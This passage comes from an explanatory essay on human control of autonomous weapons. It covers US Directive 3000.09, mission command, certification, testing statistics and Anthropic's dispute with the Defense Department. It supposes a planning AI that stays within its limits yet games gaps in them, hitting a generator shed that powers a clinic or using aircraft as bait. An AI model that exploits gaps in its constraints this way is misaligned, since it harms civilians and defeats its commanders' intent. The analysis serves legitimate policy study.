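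| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human part after activation | Nowhere |

States would have to agree on every exception to the default and write it as an if-then rule. The "if" part would describe the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part would state the level of control required. For example, if a gun only defends a ship against incoming missiles, then the rule might require no more than a human veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer this to a single standard, which they think would either ban defensive systems that few people object to or permit far too much elsewhere.

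Amoroso and Tamburrini don't accept that "boxed autonomy", in which people limit the weapon's area and time and then leave it alone, is enough for meaningful control. They make an exception if the limits are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets. For example, if a person identifies a particular line of enemy tanks and fires a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, they count this as human targeting because the order was so specific.

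They reach the opposite conclusion about the British Brimstone missile when it searches for targets inside a "kill box". Brimstone can't loiter, so its user must already believe there are valid targets in the box, but the missile selects which objects to hit. They say an early version that could work only this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007, the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified missile that would let a person select the target with a laser.

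By these standards, a person would have to choose the target in the radar mission once the truck had driven off, because the mission is offensive and uses several coordinated aircraft that may wait a long time for their target to reappear. But having a person confirm that it was the right truck would not stop the software from sending an aircraft over the harbour as bait. The five levels grade who chooses the target, so even a weapon at level 1 can have a wide choice of methods.

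### Control as responsiveness to reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, propose an account of control that covers methods as well as targets. They adapted it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if whatever produces those actions responds to reasons. Under their account, an autonomous system has to meet two conditions, neither of which requires anyone to watch it.

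The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The attack on the shed fails this condition. The commander had a strong reason not to cut off a clinic's power, but the software could not take that reason into account. The weapon would have chosen the same plan if the shed had powered nothing except the radar.

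Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *tracing* condition requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. If the engineers know that the planner tends to attack power supplies but have never heard of the harbour town, while the commander knows the town but not this tendency, then arguably nobody meets the condition. Veluwenkamp (2022) explains in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that such conditions are meant to avoid responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible for what happened.

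Limits help with both conditions. One person can understand a weapon with a narrow profile and a small box more easily than one that roams, and a ban on attacking power supplies makes the weapon respond to at least one of the commander's reasons. But tracking requires more than obedience to limits, because a weapon can stay inside its box without responding to any of the commander's unwritten reasons. The condition is also hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure how many of a commander's reasons a weapon responds to or to decide how many are enough.

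### Limiting how the weapon does it

Most of the limits in these proposals restrict where and when a weapon operates and what it attacks, but few restrict the methods it uses. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems that are autonomous only in functions such as navigation, so choosing a route doesn't by itself bring a weapon under the ICRC's proposed rules.

In the bait plan, all the aircraft stay inside the box, attack only the radar, make only one attack and finish before 06:00. But if the battery fires at the bait, debris may still fall on the town.

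One way to limit methods is to give the software a list of permitted actions. The programmers of a search-based planner already supply such a list, so they can easily shorten it. Removing one of the three headings at each of the ten points would cut the 590,490 plans in the earlier example to 10,240, less than 2% of the original number.

The bait plan may well be among the plans that remain, because it consists of climbing, waiting and diving, and any useful list of permitted actions would include all three. To rule it out, someone would have to think of the danger first and then add a condition, such as forbidding aircraft to fly high near the town while the battery can fire.

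A second kind of limit forbids intermediate targets. The strict version allows the weapon to attack only its final target. This rule is easy to write, and software can check it before each munition is released. It would have saved the shed, but it would also have stopped the aircraft from attacking a gun that was guarding the radar, so they would have had to find a way around the gun or give up.

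A looser version only lists forbidden targets, such as power stations, water supplies and bridges. This keeps the weapon more useful, but it works badly with software that searches for the best plan. If the list includes the generator shed but not the fuel store that supplies it, the software may well target the fuel store. People buy such a planner because it finds options nobody listed, and that same ability makes it good at finding gaps in a list. Programmers could instead lower a plan's score if it damages civilian property, but the software would still choose that plan whenever it scored well enough on everything else.

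The third option is to require approval for changes to the plan after launch. The commander approves a plan at launch, and the software must get new approval before it adds a target, enters a new area or uses a different tactic. It can make small course corrections without approval. This is the only one of the three options that can deal with dangers nobody foresaw, because a person reviews each new plan, though that person may still miss what is wrong with it.

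It also takes the most time. If the software revised its plan three times and each approval took six minutes, the aircraft would spend 18 of their 80 minutes waiting for answers. Someone also has to decide what the weapon should do if no answer comes. If it holds fire, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. If it goes ahead anyway, the requirement for approval lapses just when the operator is cut off. Falling back on the last approved plan avoids both problems, but the radar may have moved since that plan was approved.

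Limits are harder to set on trained models because engineers can't delete an action from millions of adjustable numbers. They can instead put a separate hand-written filter between the model and the aircraft's controls. The filter can stop the aircraft from crossing a line on a map or releasing a munition at a place on the no-strike list, but it can't detect that a harmless-looking climb is meant to draw fire.

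The ban on attacking anything except the final target seems to be the best trade-off. It rules out the most direct kind of harm, doesn't make the weapon less useful on missions with only one thing worth attacking, and doesn't require anyone to predict the software's plans. Commanders need much more foresight to set limits on tactics such as the bait, and a commander with that foresight has less need of a weapon that plans for itself.

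### When the situation changes after launch

Limits set at 04:40 reflect what people knew then. When two ambulances pull up beside the radar truck at 05:45, those limits do not make the weapon wait.

Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise an approach favoured by the Dutch government, known as the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while planning the attack. They accept that it may work for targets that people have already located and mapped. But if a weapon spends hours looking for targets, the conditions that justified launching it may no longer hold when it finds one. The state still has a duty of care towards civilians at that point but can no longer carry it out.

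The ICRC agrees that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

Defenders of limits can reply that users should set them tightly enough that little is likely to change during the search. A ten-minute search leaves much less time for ambulances to arrive than an 80-minute one. A radar is also still a military object at the end of the search, which may not be true of a bus. If the user can't account for reasonably foreseeable changes, the limits are too loose and the weapon should not be launched.

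A user can also prepare for changes without knowing exactly what they will be. For example, the user could set the weapon to hold fire if another vehicle comes within 50 metres of the radar. That would protect the ambulances, but an enemy who worked out the rule could protect every radar by parking a lorry next to it.

This reply is convincing for a warship in an exclusion zone with few other ships. It is weaker for a truck on a ridge above a town, because the radar's surroundings can change even while its status stays the same. The ICRC doesn't rely on limits alone in such places. It would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether and, wherever feasible, have a person ready to intervene. It adds that the law may require the commander to use another available weapon if that weapon would let someone intervene before the strike and so reduce the harm to civilians.

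## The case that a commander's judgment is enough

At 04:40 the commander in the radar mission decides that the radar is worth destroying, that four aircraft planning their own raid are a suitable way to do it, and that the risk to the harbour town is acceptable. Some officials and military lawyers think these are the decisions that matter. In their view, if a responsible person makes them with good information, the use of force already reflects human judgment, and nobody has to watch the aircraft afterwards.

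The United States comes close to this position in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023.

### What the American directive requires

The directive's central rule requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, confirms that the omission was intentional. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) would drop the term "loop" because it implies continuous oversight of each attack, which even conventional weapons don't get.

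The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains the standard as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The word "how" is awkward when aircraft plan their own raid, because the commander decides how to use them but leaves the method of attack to them.

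In a 2018 working paper for the CCW talks on human-machine interaction, the US government explained that the "appropriate" level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations, and even between functions of the same weapon. It also argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends has plenty of control over it but exercises little judgment. Horowitz adds that the US government has always opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

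The point about the button is good, and Sharkey made much the same objection to having humans approve targets that a program has selected. But the standard is so flexible that it is hard to fail, and Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that it still has no formal or agreed definition.

The directive is more specific about procedure. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the armed forces can field them. Weapons that only defend ships and bases, such as the Phalanx, are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist of rules that already existed. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it works. Officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023)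 which weapons had gone through it. Congress has since required the Pentagon to send its defence committees a yearly report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, and to notify it of any waiver.

The directive also requires that, after launch, a weapon complete its attacks within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

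In the radar mission, aircraft that had found no radar by 06:00 would have to stop or ask. A weapon that moved its own search box over the town would break the rule. The generator shed is a harder case because the attack on it happens inside the box and before the deadline. The commander never intended to cut off a clinic, but software can check a clock and a map much more easily than an intention, so nothing would prompt the aircraft to stop.

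The directive still requires some supervision. Trained operators must have an interface they can readily understand, and it must be possible to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon could perhaps meet the second requirement by withdrawing a faulty weapon between missions, but that would not help during the mission in which the fault appeared.

### The directive in 2026

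On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and called for yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one.

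The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but also to make sure their AI systems are controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A new directive that applied this definition to each mission would require more monitoring than the current one does.

The order worried some members of Congress. In a letter that month, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops and whether 90 days was enough time for analysis. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official responded to such concerns by saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

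The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, at least in the usual sense of the phrase. Horowitz thinks officials who say it does are confusing two loops. Someone always authorizes an operation and is responsible for it, but nobody has to approve each attack within it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and then added a list of things that the weapons must have:

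- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to make it possible
- a way to intervene or terminate
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also write the senior review into law, set testing criteria, create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI or autonomy to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Much of the text came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

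These provisions would change the standard a good deal. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its own target and that nobody can overrule after launch. He thinks it would meet the current standard, because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator decided to fire. The missile would seem to fail the committee's requirement for a way to intervene, unless a self-destruct timer counts as one. The committee evidently wants supervision after launch as well as judgment before it.

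### Why a decision before launch might be enough

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two specialists in the law of war, made the best-known legal argument in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), partly in reply to *Losing Humanity*. They argued that even a fully autonomous weapon always involves human decisions, because someone has to program it and someone has to decide to use it in a particular place. In their view, people can make the legally required judgments at those points.

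Proportionality is the hardest of these judgments. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that machines would soon judge military advantage well on their own. But a person could set a limit in advance on the acceptable harm for a given type of target, and the weapon could estimate the likely harm and hold fire if the estimate exceeded that limit.

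For example, the commander in the radar mission might accept damage to an empty barn but not to any occupied building. The software would then estimate the damage, but the commander would already have decided how much damage the mission justified.

But the radar's military value can change. If the commander wants it destroyed because bombers are due at 06:00, and headquarters cancels the bombers at 05:20, destroying it may bring much less advantage. The limit set at 04:40 would then allow too much harm. Commanders can guard against this by setting strict limits, but strict limits will also rule out some attacks that would have been justified.

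The 2018 US working paper instead emphasizes whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This is a sensible test, and it would count the attack on the shed as a failure even though the aircraft obeyed every limit. But the test describes a good outcome without explaining what would make it likely once the commander has stopped watching.

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, argues that the debate focuses too much on the person who releases the weapon. In a planned NATO air operation, a commander sets objectives. Staff then develop and check possible targets, and work out which weapons would suit each one and what harm might follow. The commander approves the targets and assigns forces, a crew plans and flies the mission, and others assess the results.

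The pilot at the end of the targeting process may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, on coordinates somebody else supplied, knowing little about how the staff estimated the risk to civilians. If control required the pilot to understand the strike fully at the moment of release, many ordinary air strikes would lack control. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over many people and should be looked for across the whole process.

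Her account usefully corrects the picture of one operator with one button, but it gives less support to weapons that choose their own methods. In the air strike, the staff examined the building that the bomb would hit, whereas in the radar mission nobody examined the shed, because nobody knew that the software would attack it. Even if a hundred people carefully check a target list at headquarters, they will not have assessed a target that is added later, at 05:35.

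The people in the process can also pass a mistake along. NOTUS reports that during the war in Iran, American forces struck a girls' school they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Tan points out that AI already automates or advises on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon. If software proposes the target, estimates the harm and recommends the weapon, the commander's approval may be the only human judgment left, and it may rest on very little independent information.

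Horowitz's examples suggest where the argument works best. He thinks a commander's authorization could be enough for the Phalanx, whose operator switches it to automatic mode when there are too many missiles to handle, and for the AI-guided missile. He thinks it could also be enough for a hypothetical drone aircraft ordered to hunt enemy bombers in an active war zone, provided testing had shown the aircraft could identify its targets accurately.

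But he expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrower set of missions, because it could meet so many different circumstances and targets. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield. So even a leading defender of the American standard doesn't think the decision to launch is always enough.

The delay between spotting a target and reaching it also matters. Tan describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law.

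Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute (an invented figure) of something happening that would have changed the commander's mind. If a missile flies for one minute, the commander's decision is out of date on 1% of launches. That rises to 18% after Tan's 20 minutes and 55% after the radar mission's 80 minutes. Some of those changes would trigger limits the commander had set in advance, such as holding fire near other vehicles, but others wouldn't. Comparing the radar mission with an ordinary missile leaves out most of this difference.

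### The comparison with mission command

Commanders already leave the choice of methods to subordinates for hours at a time. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. The approach goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command.

The commander could give the radar mission to a lieutenant with thirty soldiers, with the same order to disable the radar by 06:00 and stay inside the box. The lieutenant would choose the route and tactics and might be out of radio contact most of the way. Nobody would say that the commander had stopped commanding. Defenders of autonomous weapons ask why a commander who can trust a lieutenant with this much freedom would lose control by giving the same freedom to a machine.

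Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) base a proposal on this comparison in *Meaningful Human Command*. They think "meaningful human control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it, so the phrase fits less well as machines become more capable. They would replace "control" with "command". In the Australian doctrine they draw on, commanders have authority, responsibility and accountability, and their job is to make decisions and lead, while control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Under their proposal, commanders of machines would state their intent, set the acceptable risk and define the outcome they want.

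Mission command describes the radar mission better than most of the vocabulary in the treaty debate does. It makes explicit that the person has handed over the choice of methods, and it raises the question of what that person is still responsible for. Mission command still requires someone to watch, since the last of the four functions that Hepworth and colleagues list is to monitor and assess the situation and progress. A commander who sends out the lieutenant will normally want reports, and will change the order if the bombers are cancelled. Hepworth and colleagues also answer both "yes" and "no" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command, because the answer depends on what the machine does and on its role beside people.

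Another version of the comparison draws on the legal doctrine of command responsibility. Under this doctrine, commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control.

Applied to the aircraft, the model would require the commander to have real power over the weapon, find out how it tends to behave, and act on what they learned. If the planner attacked a clinic's power supply on Monday, and the commander sent it out beside a town on Tuesday with the same settings, the commander couldn't dismiss any resulting harm as bad luck. But someone would have to discover on Monday what the planner had done, which requires records and a review after each mission. The repository of failures and near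 misses in the Senate draft would help with this, though reviewing Monday's attack afterward would not prevent the clinic from losing power.

### What a lieutenant can do that the aircraft can't

The comparison with mission command depends on the aircraft being enough like the lieutenant. They differ in at least four ways.

The lieutenant and the commander have both lived in towns, gone through similar training and probably sat in the same briefing. So the lieutenant knows without being told that the commander wouldn't want to disable a radar in a way that also cuts off a clinic. Mission orders can be short because the lieutenant already understands so much of what they mean.

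A search-based planner has none of this background and will choose the shed because its scoring formula favors it. Defenders can reply that commanders should write fuller orders, and that newer software needs less explanation. A planner that included a language model could read a statement of intent in ordinary English, and might well check what else the generator powers. If it also had a map of the power lines, it could probably match much of this advantage. The commander would still find it harder to know how far to rely on it, partly because, as Schwarz argued, frequent software updates may keep people from ever learning how it behaves.

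If something about the shed looks odd, a lieutenant can also radio the commander to ask about it, or send a soldier down the slope to check. The American directive similarly requires machines to get more input or stop if they can't finish within their limits. Software can also be set to request input whenever its confidence in a target falls below some level.

However, the aircraft would send a query only if something triggered it. If the software correctly identifies the building as a generator shed with 97% confidence, it has no uncertainty to report. People often miss things too. Defenders can also point out that the lieutenant may have no working radio, and that armies developed mission command partly because commanders couldn't reach their subordinates. This is a fair reply to the claim that a broken link always means a loss of command. But an officer who can't get an answer can still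 reconsider the order, while a weapon can only follow the instructions it has for that case.

Soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that are clearly unlawful. Designers can program a machine to reject any such order that they can specify in advance. If the no-strike list includes a hospital, software can block an attack on it every time, even when the commander is angry and the unit is frightened. Defenders are right that people have a poor record of refusing unlawful orders. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers, and most of those who received the orders obeyed them.

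But at My Lai a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw what was happening, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and got some of them out. Nobody had given him a rule for that. A weapon with a language model might recognize some unlawful orders that nobody had listed, but armies may not want to buy a weapon that can refuse orders on its own judgment. It could also refuse a good order by mistake, perhaps while a ship is under attack. The White House memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and requires them to operate lawfully, but it doesn't explain what a system should do if the two conflict.

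The last difference is that a court martial can send the lieutenant to prison, and the lieutenant knows this while deciding whether to blow up the shed. A machine can't be punished in any ordinary sense, since it has no career or freedom to lose. The nearest equivalent is to give plans that harm civilians a lower score, which works only for harms that the programmers thought of and the software can detect.

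Defenders reply that punishment is mainly a way to improve behaviour, and that engineers have more direct ways. If they correct the planner after the attack on the shed, every copy changes, whereas punishing one lieutenant may teach the others very little. That's true, but every copy will have had the same fault until then. Defenders add that the commander remains accountable. But without a lieutenant who might also have to answer for the attack, the commander may be the only person accountable, and can honestly say that nobody could have expected the software to choose the shed. A court may not accept that excuse, but a commander who expects it to work has less reason to be careful before launch.

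A decision before launch may well be enough for shells and missiles, though they also have none of the lieutenant's qualities. But when an order leaves the methods open, a commander needs a subordinate's good sense. The lieutenant on the ridge makes a second human judgment about the attack after seeing the shed and the ambulances, but nobody does so if the aircraft go instead and nobody is watching.

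## The case for testing the weapon in place of watching it

If nobody is watching when the four aircraft reach the ridge, the town's safety depends on what people learned about the weapon beforehand. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks people should put most of their effort into that earlier work anyway. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for Technology and Society, she called meaningful human control an "illusory concept" and proposed "meaningful human certification" in its place. People would establish before use that the target is legitimate and that the weapon can attack it reliably.

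Cummings argues that last-minute control asks people to do what they do badly. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had full control of their missiles. Someone on the radar plane supporting them knew the helicopters had permission to be there, but the controller talking to the pilots didn't. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. She cites research in which people under time pressure ignored relevant information, and adds that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react.

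Cummings's other example is the American bomb that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers missed the mistake. She concludes that for a fixed target, people have the most meaningful control when they approve it.

This example also counts against Cummings's argument, because the embassy was an approved target. The checks before launch let the wrong building through, and no later check caught the error. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen, but replies that it is at least clear who is accountable for them.

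### Certifying the use and certifying the design

Cummings wants people to certify both how a weapon will be used and how it is built. A senior decision-maker certifies the use, which Cummings calls the strategic layer, by confirming that a target is lawful and setting the conditions under which it stays lawful. The manufacturer and the armed forces certify the design by showing that the weapon can identify and engage such a target with better-than-human odds.

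She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile passes when people send it against a well-mapped building, because it is more accurate than a pilot and never gets tired or frightened. But few targets are that simple. For targets that move or appear suddenly, she would require proof that a weapon does significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying targets and at responding to events. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

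The commander certified the radar as a target, and the engineers certified that the aircraft can recognize radars. Neither certified an attack on the generator shed, because the software generated that plan after both had finished. Certifying a weapon that chooses its own methods therefore means certifying how it plans, which is much harder than certifying how well it recognizes a radar.

Cummings doesn't think engineers can do this yet. In 2019 she wrote that they didn't know how to test machine-learning systems for possible errors. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) called for barring generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, from controlling any weapon until people can model and predict its hallucinations (confident but false outputs). Her argument for certification therefore also implies that many of these weapons shouldn't be fielded now.

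### Arkin's claim about machines and soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has long argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he pointed out that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to save its own life, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. It doesn't get angry or take revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors quickly. He also had a low opinion of how soldiers behave, and cited a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

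Arkin attached conditions to this. He expected the robots to behave better than people, not perfectly. He had in mind narrow missions, such as clearing buildings or finding snipers, with robots working beside soldiers rather than replacing them. He expected the research to take a long time, and he has supported a moratorium on these weapons until they can meet the standard. If they do meet it, he thinks, as does Cummings, that there may be a moral duty to use them.

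Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, makes a more modest version of the argument in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan which found that mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted. People made most of those mistakes, and he thinks AI could prevent some of them.

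Part of Arkin's argument doesn't require autonomy, though. Someone flying a drone from a distant base is in no danger either, and can also wait before firing. The fair comparison is often between an autonomous weapon and the same weapon under human supervision, not a robot and a frightened soldier.

### Three thousand missions without a failure

Suppose engineers want to show that a weapon attacks the wrong thing on fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions. If the true failure rate is *p* and the missions are independent, the chance of flying *n* missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers need enough missions that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time:

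0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,995

Dividing 3 by a failure rate gives roughly the number of trials a weapon must complete without failing to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is lower. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials. The 95% means that a weapon with that failure rate or a worse one would rarely pass, not that a weapon that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

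If each mission lasts 80 minutes, like the radar search, 2,995 missions take 166 days of non-stop flying. One failure raises the number of missions needed to about 4,740. Even a weapon that fails once in 2,000 missions, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 missions without a failure.

Showing that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than people may take less work. If pilots attack the wrong target once in 100 missions (an invented figure), 299 missions without a failure are enough to show that the weapon does better. But testers also have to measure the pilots' error rate under the same conditions.

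The case for watching a weapon would be weaker if the weapon had passed its tests. Suppose only 1 attack in 1,000 is wrong, and the operator performs as in the earlier example, stopping 53% of wrong attacks and vetoing 10% of justified ones. Over 1,000 attacks, the operator has about an even chance of stopping the wrong one and will veto about 100 of the others. If those 100 attacks were defending a ship, supervision would probably lead to more deaths than it prevented. The operator might learn to veto less often, but would then probably miss more of the wrong attacks.

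### A test range without a clinic

All of this holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose 30 of the 2,995 missions took place in fog, and all 30 went well. We could then say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in fog is below about 9.5%. An enemy that noticed how little the weapon had been tested in fog could wait for fog before switching on its radars, and the army would then be using the weapon mainly in the conditions it knew least about.

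Enemies also create conditions that nobody has tested. They can paint a lorry to look like a radar truck, park the real truck beside a school, or send out false signals. This is less of a problem in ordinary safety testing, because hazards such as bad weather don't adapt to an aircraft's weaknesses.

Testing is even harder when the weapon chooses its own methods. The small planner described earlier could produce 590,490 plans, so 2,995 missions would try at most 0.5% of them. A small sample can be enough if it is random, as in a poll of voters, but nobody can draw a random sample of future battles. The software also fits its plan to the map, so in a new town it may produce plans that never appeared on the test range, and such plans often surprise even its builders.

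The engineers might also misjudge what they see. On a desert range, the generator shed would power only the radar. If the aircraft blew up the shed, the radar would lose power, nobody would be hurt, and the engineers would record a success. The weapon could pass all 2,995 missions using the same method that cuts off the clinic's power in the harbour town. The engineers would have to put a clinic on the range, or at least ask what else each target might be connected to in real use.

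A planner without built-in randomness produces the same plan every time it gets the same map and sensor data, so flying one scenario 3,000 times provides little more information than flying it once.

### Legal reviews and software that changes

States already have a legal duty to examine weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when the state starts to study or develop the weapon. Each state runs its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them or show them to anyone else.

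*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that the United States hasn't joined the protocol but has reviewed the legality of weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. The paper distinguishes this review, which assesses whether forces could use a weapon lawfully, from the senior officials' review under Directive 3000.09 and from the testing that shows what the weapon can do. All three draw on much the same evidence, so weak testing also undermines the legal review.

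Reviewers normally consider a weapon in its expected use. For a guided bomb, they can examine the bomb and how crews will drop it. A weapon that makes its own plans chooses its methods after the review, so reviewers have to judge what kinds of methods it is likely to choose.

Updates are a further problem because testing one version of a model can take longer than building the next. The common view is that a significant modification calls for a new legal review, but Wood and Hamilton argue that software now changes faster than anyone can review it. Armed forces have good reason to retrain a model on fresh battlefield data, but small changes to the training data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so engineers can't assume that the old results still apply. If they retrained the radar weapon every month and repeated the full test each time, they would need six sets of aircraft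 flying day and night to finish before the next version arrived.

Wood and Hamilton don't think reducing bureaucracy can solve this. They would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, whom companies could consult if they wished, and make review continuous throughout development. An adviser could have asked about clinics before anyone built the test range, when the problem was easy to fix. But their proposal doesn't reduce the number of missions needed to prove a low failure rate, and they say themselves that it is not a complete solution.

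### Getting by with fewer trials

Engineers can get more trials through simulation. With a thousand copies of the software running side by side, they could finish 2,995 radar missions in about four hours. They could also add towns, power lines and an enemy who adapts.

Testers who use a simulator learn how often the weapon fails in the simulator. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 real missions would go wrong in a way the simulator had missed, they would again need about 3,000 real missions. So simulation is much better for finding faults than for proving that few are left. The public tools for simulation testing also had large gaps as of 2025. *Who is Responsible?*, a survey of generative AI from that year, found only two safety test suites that simulated an adaptive enemy, and none that tested how whole systems of several AI agents fail.

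Engineers can also reduce what they have to prove. The hand-written filter described earlier, which blocks forbidden moves and shots, is far simpler than the planner, so they may be able to prove mathematically that it works. *Controllable AI* (2026), a technical article on generative models in general, explains that a benchmark score describes typical behaviour on a fixed set of tests, while a certificate based on such a proof holds for any input and states the conditions under which it can fail. For AI models, though, researchers have so far certified mostly single features or parts, not whole systems.

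Arkin proposed a filter of this kind, which he called an ethical governor. It would check each attack the robot proposed against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and block any that broke them. Such a filter also depends on its sensors. If an enemy jams or fakes the satellite signals, an aircraft may be over the town while its filter calculates that it is inside the box. *Assured autonomy* (2025) adds that safety limits have to hold along the whole path and not just at the end, which is the problem with the bait plan.

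The most practical answer may be to approve a weapon only for narrow uses. The American armed forces did this for decades, according to Work, by restricting each autonomous weapon to a class of targets, an area and a length of time. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. Testers had few conditions to cover, because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were.

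LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, could search about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers, somewhat more than the box in the radar mission. Its tests went well, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially in larger or longer searches. Work says that a data link, which would have let a person step in, could have solved the problem, although it would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack.

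### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) had a public dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for the Department's own version prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

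Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave reliability as the main reason for the limit on weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the company had offered to help improve their reliability and that the Department hadn't accepted. He also objected that the oversight such weapons need doesn't exist yet. In remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he said nobody has solved a "basic unpredictability" in AI models.

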